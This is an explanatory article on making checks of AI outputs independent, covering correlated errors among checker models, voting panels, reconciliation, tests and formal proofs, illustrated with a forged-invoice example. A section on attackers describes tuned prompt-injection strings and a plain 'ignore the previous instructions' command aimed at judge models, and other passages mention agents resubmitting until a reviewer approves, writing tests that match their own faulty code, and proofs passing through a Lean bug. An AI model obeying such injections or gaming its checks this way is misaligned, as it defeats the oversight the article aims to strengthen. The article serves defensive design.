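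Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

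Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people got them wrong in the same way. For instance, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that programs with seemingly unrelated faults, in unrelated parts of the code, also sometimes failed on the same input.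 Finding out whether two checkers are independent therefore requires counting how often they fail together, not just comparing the causes of their errors.

Redundancy still reduced failures. According to the reply, single programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and majority votes of three programs failed on 0.004%. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the gain may be smaller than it would be if programs failed independently, and they limited that conclusion to the program they studied.

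Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the failures came from one shortcut. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but programs by several agents, in all three languages, calculated the circle that passes through them.

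Majority votes of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed on an average of about 416 inputs, and none failed on more than 419. Voting eliminated nearly all the failures of individual programs, including those of one that failed 10,469 times, but left a block of inputs on which many programs failed together.

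### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

Suppose the invoice agent pays only if two checkers both approve the record, and a person reviews it if either objects. The company then loses money only when both checkers accept the same false claim, which is called false agreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows how the rate of false agreement depends on each checker's error rate and on how much their errors overlap.

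Consider only false claims, such as records with a wrong account number. Let E₁ be 1 if the first checker accepts a claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the other checker. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the two error rates, p₁ and p₂. Because the product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both checkers accept, its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is, by definition,

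Cov(E₁, E₂) = FA − p₁·p₂

A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so rearranging gives

FA = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

The product p₁·p₂ is the rate at which unrelated errors would coincide by chance. The rest of FA is the extra overlap from errors that tend to fall on the same claims. FA can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because the stricter checker must also accept every false claim that counts toward FA.

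Suppose a developer gives both checkers 1,000 wrong records. One checker accepts 100 of them (10%) and the stricter one accepts 50 (5%).

| Error correlation | Wrong records both accept | Share of the stricter checker's errors that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 5 (0.5%) | 90% |
| 0.3 | About 25 (2.5%) | About half |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 (5%) | None |

In the middle row, the standard deviations are 0.3 and about 0.218, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or nearly 2%, to the overlap. This makes false agreement about five times as common as it would be with unrelated errors.

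The correlation can't reach 1 in this example because one checker makes twice as many errors as the other. A developer who measured 0.69 might assume that the checkers were partly independent, even though the more lenient one added nothing. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a fraction of the highest value that the two error rates allow.

A developer can use the same formula to measure the correlation. If 25 of the 1,000 wrong records get past both checkers, ρ is about 0.31. The test set has to be fairly large. With only 100 wrong records, the expected number of false agreements would be 0.5 if the errors were unrelated and 2.5 if the correlation were 0.3, a difference that chance could easily hide.

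Gorbett and colleagues also partly measure shared errors when nobody knows which claims are false. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask both checkers about each claim separately. A checker that accepts both claims must have made an error, and if both checkers accept both claims, they must share one. Suppose two checkers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, they also both accept the true claim. The test then proves a false-agreement rate of at least 6%, although the real rate is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one checker rejected the true claim, so its answers were consistent and the test can't show that the shared verdict was wrong.

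This would miss the wrong-account invoice. Two reviewers that relied on the page would accept the claim that the account belongs to Harlow and reject the claim that it doesn't, so their answers would be consistent but wrong.

### How similar different models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

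On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, 349 models matched in this way 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

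Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A developer who chooses the two best models from different companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

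The match rates are weak evidence of how often two invoice reviewers would fail together, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Also, if reviewers can only approve or reject, two that are wrong about a false record always match, because both approved it. Some of the matches may also come from the questions themselves, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would push unrelated models towards the same choice.

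Gorbett and colleagues measured the overlap more directly. They had 15 open models from five families (a family is a series of models from one developer) judge claims from five test datasets. The main comparison between families used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's internal activity.

| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
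|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing a model from another family reliably lowered the correlation but barely changed false agreement. With mass-mean probes, in the three families that had more than one model, false agreement due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims. The false agreement that would occur even if errors were unrelated stayed at about 5%, because models from other families were no more accurate. The small net gain disappeared when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size.

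More accurate checkers made a bigger difference. The probes had a false-agreement rate of 9.1%, compared with 13.3% for the models' written answers, after the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes too often. Almost all of that improvement came from lower error rates, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. False-agreement rates for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn far more from testing the two models it plans to use than from checking that they come from different developers.

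A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models" with three ordinary language models that graded the same work against the same criteria. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the errors that one of them, Jev, made most confidently, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 50%. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

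A company that saves money by sending only uncertain cases to a second model would never send the confident errors, and the second model would probably have repeated most of them anyway. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, such arrangements improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. However, the study counted any disagreement with human graders as an error, and Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that the graders may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from the instructions the models had in common.

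### What a panel of models is worth

If two models aren't enough, a company could ask nine and take a vote. The panel's number of effective votes is the number of independent checkers that would provide as much information.

The formula comes from survey sampling. Suppose k checkers make errors with the same variance σ², and write φ for the average correlation between the errors of two checkers. (This is the same quantity as ρ, averaged over all pairs.) The average of k independent checkers would have a variance of σ²/k. With correlated errors, the variance is larger:

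σ²·(1 + (k−1)·φ) / k

The number of independent checkers with that same variance is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)·φ)

Nine checkers count as nine independent votes if φ, the correlation between their errors, is 0, and as one vote if φ is 1. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/φ. If φ is 0.4, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent votes.

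Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers. The main test had 1,000 items, each asking whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled every item, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

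9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so unanimity was still informative. But a company that treated nine approvals as nearly certain to be right would be badly overconfident.

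The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A company would need items with known answers to find out which member is best. Each of the three most closely correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli had the models reason before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.456.

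Ambiguity can't account for most of the shortfall, although many of these items were ambiguous and a model could be "wrong" merely by taking a reasonable minority view. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the panel was right 92.7% of the time but equivalent to only 1.99 independent votes. People aren't fully independent by this measure either, since Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to about four to six independent votes. Difficult items mislead many people at once, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

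Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three collections of questions. By the same measure, the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than Kohli's nine models. The number depends on the measure. Counting each answer as right or wrong ignores which wrong answer a model chose, and treats a question that split people 60 to 40 as if it had one correct answer. When Li and colleagues compared the models' answers with the full spread of human labels, the panel predicted that spread about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human labels would, and its errors were about as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 human labels. The count based on right and wrong answers is more relevant to a decision about whether to pay.

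Li and colleagues also found that changing a panel's members works better than adding more. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. In every test, at least one such swap raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the variety of the panel's errors by 25% to 56%. The models they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. The top models made largely the same mistakes, so removing one did little harm, and a weaker model that made different mistakes could correct the vote. The accuracy gains are small but require no extra models.

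### A second model that searches for errors

In all of these studies, the models judged a claim or an answer they were given. Reviewers often have the more open task of finding whatever is wrong with a document. A different model looks more useful for this task.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 texts, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and then had five errors planted in each. Each review took place in a fresh session. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference.

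However, GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as both Claude reviews together. Song therefore also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, using the 29 pieces of work for which every review had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, is also a different model from Claude, but it scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session.

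The fresh session itself made no reliable difference. Claude's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation.

Some evidence suggests that different models found different errors. When the same model did both reviews, 52% to 62% of the errors found in either review appeared in both, compared with 37% to 46% when the models differed. But about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms appeared to come from gaps in their own knowledge, mostly when a reviewer reported that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

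The 56.7% figure is probably high. When Song paired other runs of the same reviews, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and two Claude reviews together found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Software was used to match findings to planted errors, and nobody checked the results by hand.

Planted errors could bias the comparison in the other direction. Claude inserted these errors on purpose, and Tsui's results suggest that a model is worse at spotting the errors it makes naturally. An outside reviewer might therefore have a larger advantage on a producer's real mistakes, which would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that models from other families were more useful reviewers.

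### Why the studies seem to disagree

Extra models appear to add almost nothing in Kohli's results, while a second model appears quite helpful in Song's, although the models' errors are similarly correlated in both studies. In Song's main comparison, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, and they shared 65 of those misses. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have shared about 54. These counts give an error correlation of about 0.31, close to what the other studies found.

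| Study | What counts as an error | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Disagreeing with the most common human label | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | Accepting a false claim | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Song | Missing a planted error | Not reported | About 0.31 |

The three studies define an error differently, so their exact values aren't comparable. But none of them found models whose errors were nearly unrelated or nearly identical.

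Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how each study combines the models' answers. In Song's experiment, an error counts as found if either reviewer reports it. Each reviewer misses more than half of the errors, which leaves many for the other to find, even if they miss some of the same ones. Kohli's panel decides by majority, so if two models are right and seven are wrong, the panel is wrong.

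The studies also use different baselines. Kohli compares a panel with an ideal panel of independent judges and with its own best member. Song compares one second reviewer with another, and Gorbett and colleagues do the same when they compare model families. Neither of these last two comparisons measures whether a second checker is better than none, but in Gorbett and colleagues' study, disagreement with a second model exposed about 40% of the more accurate checker's errors on average.

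For the invoice agent, this favours holding a payment if any checker objects, even if a majority approves it. That rule produces more false alarms. If two checkers each wrongly reject 2% of honest invoices, the company will have to review up to 4% of them. The evidence also suggests choosing the second checker mainly for accuracy on the company's own documents. Song's cheap outside model added little, and in Gorbett and colleagues' tests lower error rates helped more than lower correlation. Li and colleagues' swaps don't really contradict this, because they replaced one of several strong models in a vote, whereas a company with only two checkers has no strong model to spare.

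### Attackers choose the input

All of these figures are averages over items that nobody designed to fool the checkers. Let a(x) be the probability that both checkers accept a false input x. The studies estimate the average of a(x) over ordinary inputs, but the company's risk from a determined attacker depends on the largest a(x) among the inputs the attacker can find, which can be 1 even when the average is close to zero.

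Among Ron and colleagues' programs, the worst groups of three failed on 419 of a million random inputs, or about 0.04%. That is a very low failure rate if the inputs really are random. But anyone who knew which inputs caused the shared failure could make the group fail every time by sending one of them.

Testing for correlation on ordinary items can't rule out a shared weakness. Two models' errors could be uncorrelated on 1,000 honest invoices, and both models could still be fooled by an unusual layout that wasn't among them. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at the extreme reliability needed when lives are at stake. The shared failures that matter at that level are too rare to show up in a feasible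 number of tests, but an attacker can search for them.

The formula still works for attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that the probability models engineers use for reliability also apply to security. But p₁, p₂ and ρ must then describe how the checkers respond to attacks, and their values may be very different from those for honest mistakes.

A different model can help a great deal against some attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings of characters that an automated search had tuned to make one small model, Qwen3-4B, follow planted instructions. One type of string succeeded 47.5% of the time on that model and 36.0% on a larger model from the same family. The strings mostly failed on models from other families, where the highest success rate was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If an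 attacker tuned such a string on the invoice agent's model without knowing about the reviewer, a reviewer from another family would probably resist it.

Other attacks transfer between models much more easily. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on models acting as judges transferred between open models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. Some of these attacks were plain commands, such as an order to ignore the previous instructions and give a score. Any model can read such a command, whereas a tuned string exploits quirks of one model's weights. An attacker who knows about both checkers can also tune an attack against them together.

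Using different models also has limited benefit when an attack works well on each checker separately. If the attack fools the two checkers at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate of false agreement can't fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, a forged invoice that fools one checker 80% of the time and the other 60% of the time must fool both at least 40% of the time, however different the two models are.

The wrong-account invoice is close to the extreme case. For models that see only the page, p₁ and p₂ are both close to 100%, and so is false agreement. The square roots in the formula are then close to zero, so the correlation makes almost no difference. Nine more models reading the same page would also approve the payment.

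## What makes verification of an output independent

A clerk who looked up Harlow's account in the company's own records would catch the wrong account on the invoice, because the forger couldn't change those records. The clerk wouldn't need to be smarter than the models that read only the page.

Independent verification is a check whose evidence, method and authority don't depend on the producer or on the input under suspicion. A developer can test any proposed check with three questions:

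1. **Evidence:** does the check use evidence that the suspect input could not have altered?
2. **Method:** does it fail for different reasons than the producer?
3. **Authority:** can the producer override it?

| Check on the invoice record | Evidence the sender can't alter | Fails for different reasons | Producer can't override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | No | Yes | Yes, if the payment software enforces it |
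| Same-model review | No | Mostly not | Yes, if the payment software enforces it |
| Cross-model review | No | Partly | Yes, if the payment software enforces it |
| Comparison with the company's supplier list | Yes, if an email can't change the list | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't edit the list or pay without the check |

The format check does well on method and authority but lets both forgeries through, because it uses no evidence about who owns the account.

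A reviewer lacks authority if the agent can resubmit a rejected record until it passes. If the reviewer wrongly approves a bad record 5% of the time, at random, the chance of at least one approval in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The payment software should therefore limit the number of attempts and treat a rejection as final until a person has looked at it.

### Independence in engineering standards

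Engineers who build spacecraft and other critical systems have long had rules about who may check whose work. IEEE (2005), the engineering association, defined independent verification in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012 by three kinds of independence:

- **Technical:** the checkers did not help develop the software, and they form their own understanding of the problem.
- **Managerial:** a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
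- **Financial:** the developers don't control the checkers' budget.

IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition. NASA uses the same three categories. *SWE-141*, in NASA's software engineering handbook, requires independent verification for human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion, and some cheaper high-priority missions. The checkers can't belong to a company associated with the developer. According to NASA's *IV&V Overview*, a central directorate funds the programme, although projects may also pay for services directly.

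The IEEE standard compares five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works alongside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
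| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who wrote the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who attend the developers' reviews | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Technical independence corresponds roughly to the method test. IEEE warns that internal checkers may miss an error because they share the assumptions that led the developers to miss it. This is also the main weakness of same-model review in a fresh session. Under the standard, checkers can share tools such as compilers with the developers, but newly shared tools must first pass tests for faults that could mask errors in the software. A language model that both produces and reviews a record is a shared tool in this sense, so a company should measure how often it accepts its own mistakes before relying on the review.

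Managerial and financial independence both concern authority. A 1993 National Academies Press report on Space Shuttle software noted that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut independent checks when they should expand them. The same could happen at the invoice company if the team responsible for paying bills quickly also sets the reviewer's threshold, because a week of late payments would give that team a reason to loosen it.

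None of the three categories matches the evidence test. The standards mainly guard against bias, pressure and shared blind spots among people trying to build something that works. They don't focus on an outsider who forges the documents the checkers read. A company could hire a separate firm to review its payments, fund it generously, and still lose €4,180 if the firm's only evidence was the forged invoice.

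### Recomputing a result from original records

One way to get better evidence is to calculate the answer again from records that the producer didn't supply. For Harlow's bill, the software would:

1. fetch the company's purchase order, which shows 110 boxes at €38 each
2. fetch the warehouse's delivery record, which shows how many boxes arrived
3. multiply the number delivered by the agreed price, without using the invoice
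4. compare the result with the amount in the agent's record.

If only 100 boxes arrived, the numbers on the invoice still add up to €4,180, whereas the company's own records give €3,800.

This method relies on the order, the delivery record and the code that does the calculation. It can't detect a wrong account number, because neither the order nor the delivery record contains an account number. It also misses any mistake that the code shares with the agent. If Harlow has issued a credit note for damaged boxes and neither the code nor the agent deducts it, both will produce the same amount, which will be too high.

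IEEE recommends a similar technique for reused software whose original documents are missing. Engineers write a simple model of what the software should do, run both on the same cases and investigate any differences. IEEE acknowledges that an error in the model can mask a similar error in the software, but considers this unlikely if the two come from independent sources. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to be less confident, since programmers who never spoke to each other still made some of the same mistakes. The danger is smaller when the recalculation is very simple, as it is here.

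### Matching against a separate ledger

In matching, the software compares each claim in the record with an entry that someone made earlier for another purpose, without working anything out again. Accountants call this reconciliation. Before the invoice agent's payment goes out, the software would look up Harlow by its supplier number, compare the account number with the one on file, find the order that the invoice refers to, and confirm that the company hasn't already paid for it.

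Comparing the account number catches both forgeries. The other comparisons catch different frauds, such as a bill for paper that nobody ordered or a second copy of a genuine invoice. After payment, the company can also compare its ledger with the bank's statement. Because the bank keeps its own record of where the money went, this can reveal a payment that bypassed the normal checks, though it won't prevent the loss.

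The company now has to trust the ledger, everyone who can edit it, and the rule for deciding that two entries match. A false entry in the ledger would pass the check. A dishonest supplier could also bill for goods the company ordered but never deliver them, unless the software checks the delivery record.

A mismatched entry doesn't prove fraud, since Harlow may have changed banks. The software can stop the payment, but someone then has to find out which account number is right.

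### Running code against tests

A language model's output may also be a program, which software can test by running it. Each test pairs an input with the result the program should produce. The testing software runs the program on that input and compares the actual result with the expected one. A wrong result fails the test, however confident or persuasive the program's author is.

Suppose the company asks a coding agent to write the rule that any payment above €5,000 needs a manager's approval. Useful tests would include payments of €4,180, €5,000 and €5,001, because programmers often make mistakes at the boundary. A program that passes may still be wrong for an input nobody tried, such as a payment in another currency. It may also pass because a test's expected result is wrong.

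Wrong expected results are a serious problem when models write the tests. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write tests from descriptions of what programs should do. On each of seven sets of problems, about 80% or more of the faulty tests had a wrong expected result, and the rest had an unsuitable input. An input that triggers a fault exposes it only if the test expects the right result. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites for AI-written code caught at most about 30% of faults, even with inputs that triggered the faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour.

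### When the producer writes the tests

Suppose the coding agent misreads the limit as €50,000. If it also writes the tests, it may include one that expects a €20,000 payment to go through without approval. The program passes this test. The test runs the code and checks the result, but the expected result came from the same misreading as the code.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which model-written tests tended to record what a program did, not what its author intended. When models wrote tests from faulty code, the share of faults detected fell from 25% to about 14%. Developers often judge generated tests by whether they pass and how much of the code they run, which can hide the problem because a test that expects the faulty behaviour does well on both measures. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025),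 a review of 178 publications, also treats agreement between tests and faulty code as a central unsolved problem.

A more independent procedure is to write the expected results from the business requirement without looking at the program, so that the test writer doesn't rely on code that may be faulty. Ma (2026) tried this in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* with five models and ten real bugs from a widely used Java library. The models' expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the software under test. Accuracy varied considerably between models and between bugs, and ten bugs are too few to establish how well the method works in general.

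If the requirement is wrong, the tests will be wrong too, so someone who knows the company's policy should confirm the most important examples. This takes little time for a rule about a €5,000 limit. The coding agent also must not be able to edit or delete a test that its program fails.

### Juries of models compared with execution

In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (February 2026), Ullah and Serwadda used execution to test how well models review code without running it. Fifteen open models turned 82 plain-language requests into queries for an online shop's database, and the six most accurate then served as judges. Ullah and Serwadda formed all 63 possible juries of one to six judges and had each jury assess the 492 queries those six models had written.

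Each judge saw the request, the structure of the database and the proposed query. A jury accepted a query only if every member judged it correct. To establish which queries were correct, the researchers ran each one alongside a human-written query on ten databases with different contents, and the results had to match on all ten. One database would not have been enough, because a wrong query can return the right result by chance. For example, a query that counts orders will return the correct number of customers if every customer has ordered exactly once.

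The study scored each jury by

J = (share of correct queries accepted) − (share of wrong queries accepted)

A perfect jury scores 1, and a jury that always accepts or always rejects scores 0. The best single judge scored just under 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones.

The best juries of two or three improved J only slightly, and the choice of members mattered as well as their number. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. Because each judge had a veto, adding judges could only move both results in that direction. CodeLlama 34B was almost useless as a judge of its own queries, with a J of about 0, while the strongest models judged their own work well.

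The exact rates are uncertain. Five of the six models wrote correct queries for almost all the requests, so there were probably few wrong queries to test the juries on. Current models would presumably be better judges than these. But even a better judge that only reads a query has to predict what the database will return, whereas running the query shows the actual result.

The researchers' test isn't available in ordinary use because it needs a correct query for comparison, and a company that already had one wouldn't need the model's. A company can instead build a tiny test database and have someone work out the answers by hand. If it contains three unpaid Harlow invoices for €100, €200 and €300, a query for the total owed should return €600. A query that counts one invoice twice will fail, but one that mishandles credit notes will pass unless the database contains a credit note.

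### Checking a formal proof

Formal proof is the clearest case of a check that doesn't depend on the producer. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The kernel applies the same check regardless of who wrote the proof or why, and persuasive wording can't get a bad step accepted.

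A proof checker can safely read a file from an untrusted source because a formal proof contains everything needed to establish that its theorem follows from its assumptions. Establishing who owns an account listed on an invoice requires evidence from outside the invoice.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper, that the two proofs appeared about four hours apart and both came with formal versions. Anthropic's version, written in Lean, has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an even longer proof, for which Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.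 The kernel checks all 13 million lines, so nobody has to read them to rely on the result.

The same method works for some properties of software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The invoice company could have someone prove that its payment software never sends money to an account that isn't on the supplier list. Unlike a set of tests, the proof would cover every possible input, but it wouldn't establish that the accounts on the list are correct.

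### What the formal statement says

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the theorem in the file, but it can't determine whether that theorem is the one its author meant. Suppose the company wants a proof that its bank balance never falls below zero. A programmer might write the balance after a payment as a subtraction of natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. This subtraction stops at zero, so an account with €3,000 that pays out €4,180 has a balance of 0 in the formal statement. The theorem is true and easy to prove, but the real account can still be overdrawn.

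Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such faults in five widely used collections of Lean problems and their later versions. Automated checks of about 10,000 problems raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the software proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradicted each other. Contradictory assumptions are especially dangerous because any conclusion can be proved from them, and the kernel will accept the proof. The counts include problems repeated across versions of the same collection, so they aren't error rates.

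Verification loses its independence at this point if the producer writes both the proof and the statement, as it does when a coding agent writes its own tests. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives an example from October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems. OpenAI's Lean theorem gave a slightly slower running time than its paper, but one that would still refute the conjecture. Anthropic's paper explains that AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed one. The kernel checked the steps, so readers didn't have to trust those models about them, but they did have to trust a review by instances of the model that wrote both versions to know that the two matched.

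Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that a person could check it, and a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements by hand. Checking a statement takes much less work than reading the proof, but it can still require expertise. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers and powers, while a statement about algorithms depends on definitions of what a computer is and how to count its steps, which the reader also has to check. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalizations, likewise warns that a person still needs to verify that the formal statements match the original papers.

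Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, tested how well models can do this comparison, and whether mechanical checks help. They combined three methods:

- **Model review:** one model compared the formal statement with the original. In a separate comparison, another model first translated the formal statement back into plain English without seeing the original.
- **Numerical check:** software calculated both sides of a formula at sample points to see whether they agreed.
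- **Vacuity check:** software looked for statements that were true for empty reasons. One technique replaced the conclusion with a meaningless one. If the proof still worked, the assumptions probably contradicted each other.

| Method | Wrong statements accepted, function library | Correct statements flagged, function library | Wrong statements accepted, undergraduate problems | Correct statements flagged, undergraduate problems |
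|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 24.9% | 12.1% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 9.7% | 17.6% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Combined method | 1.7% | 45.1% | 6.9% | 14.7% |

The combined method accepted the fewest wrong statements but also raised the most false alarms. The function library is the team's own project, and the test set included deliberate errors modelled on the project's past mistakes, so the result on the library may overstate the method's performance. On the undergraduate problems, the mechanical checks caught only three wrong statements that the model reviews had missed.

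The checks were much more useful on a third collection, of graduate-level problems. The numerical check flagged 41 statements that were labelled correct in the collection, and all 41 had real defects. In most cases, the original mathematics was wrong and the formal version matched it. According to one problem, a certain error would stay below a constant C times |z|² for every suitable function. For the function eᶻ, the error is |z|, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|. No constant satisfies this, because 1/|z| grows without limit as z approaches 0.

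Every model that compared the two versions of this problem correctly accepted the translation as faithful, but only the calculation showed that the source was false. Similarly, a reviewer who compares the wrong-account invoice with the agent's record is right that they contain the same number.

### Which axioms the proof uses

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, so a file could declare the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it by citing that axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets a writer leave a gap in a proof to fill later.

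Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and any unfinished gaps in the proof appear in that list. Most mathematics needs only three standard axioms. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) ran the command on every proof that compiled, because a proof can compile and still be incomplete.

The check also depends on the software around the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success when the kernel hadn't checked the theorem. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, relied on this bug. Some other commands require trusting Lean's compiler, which is far larger than the kernel and has had bugs that led to proofs of false statements.

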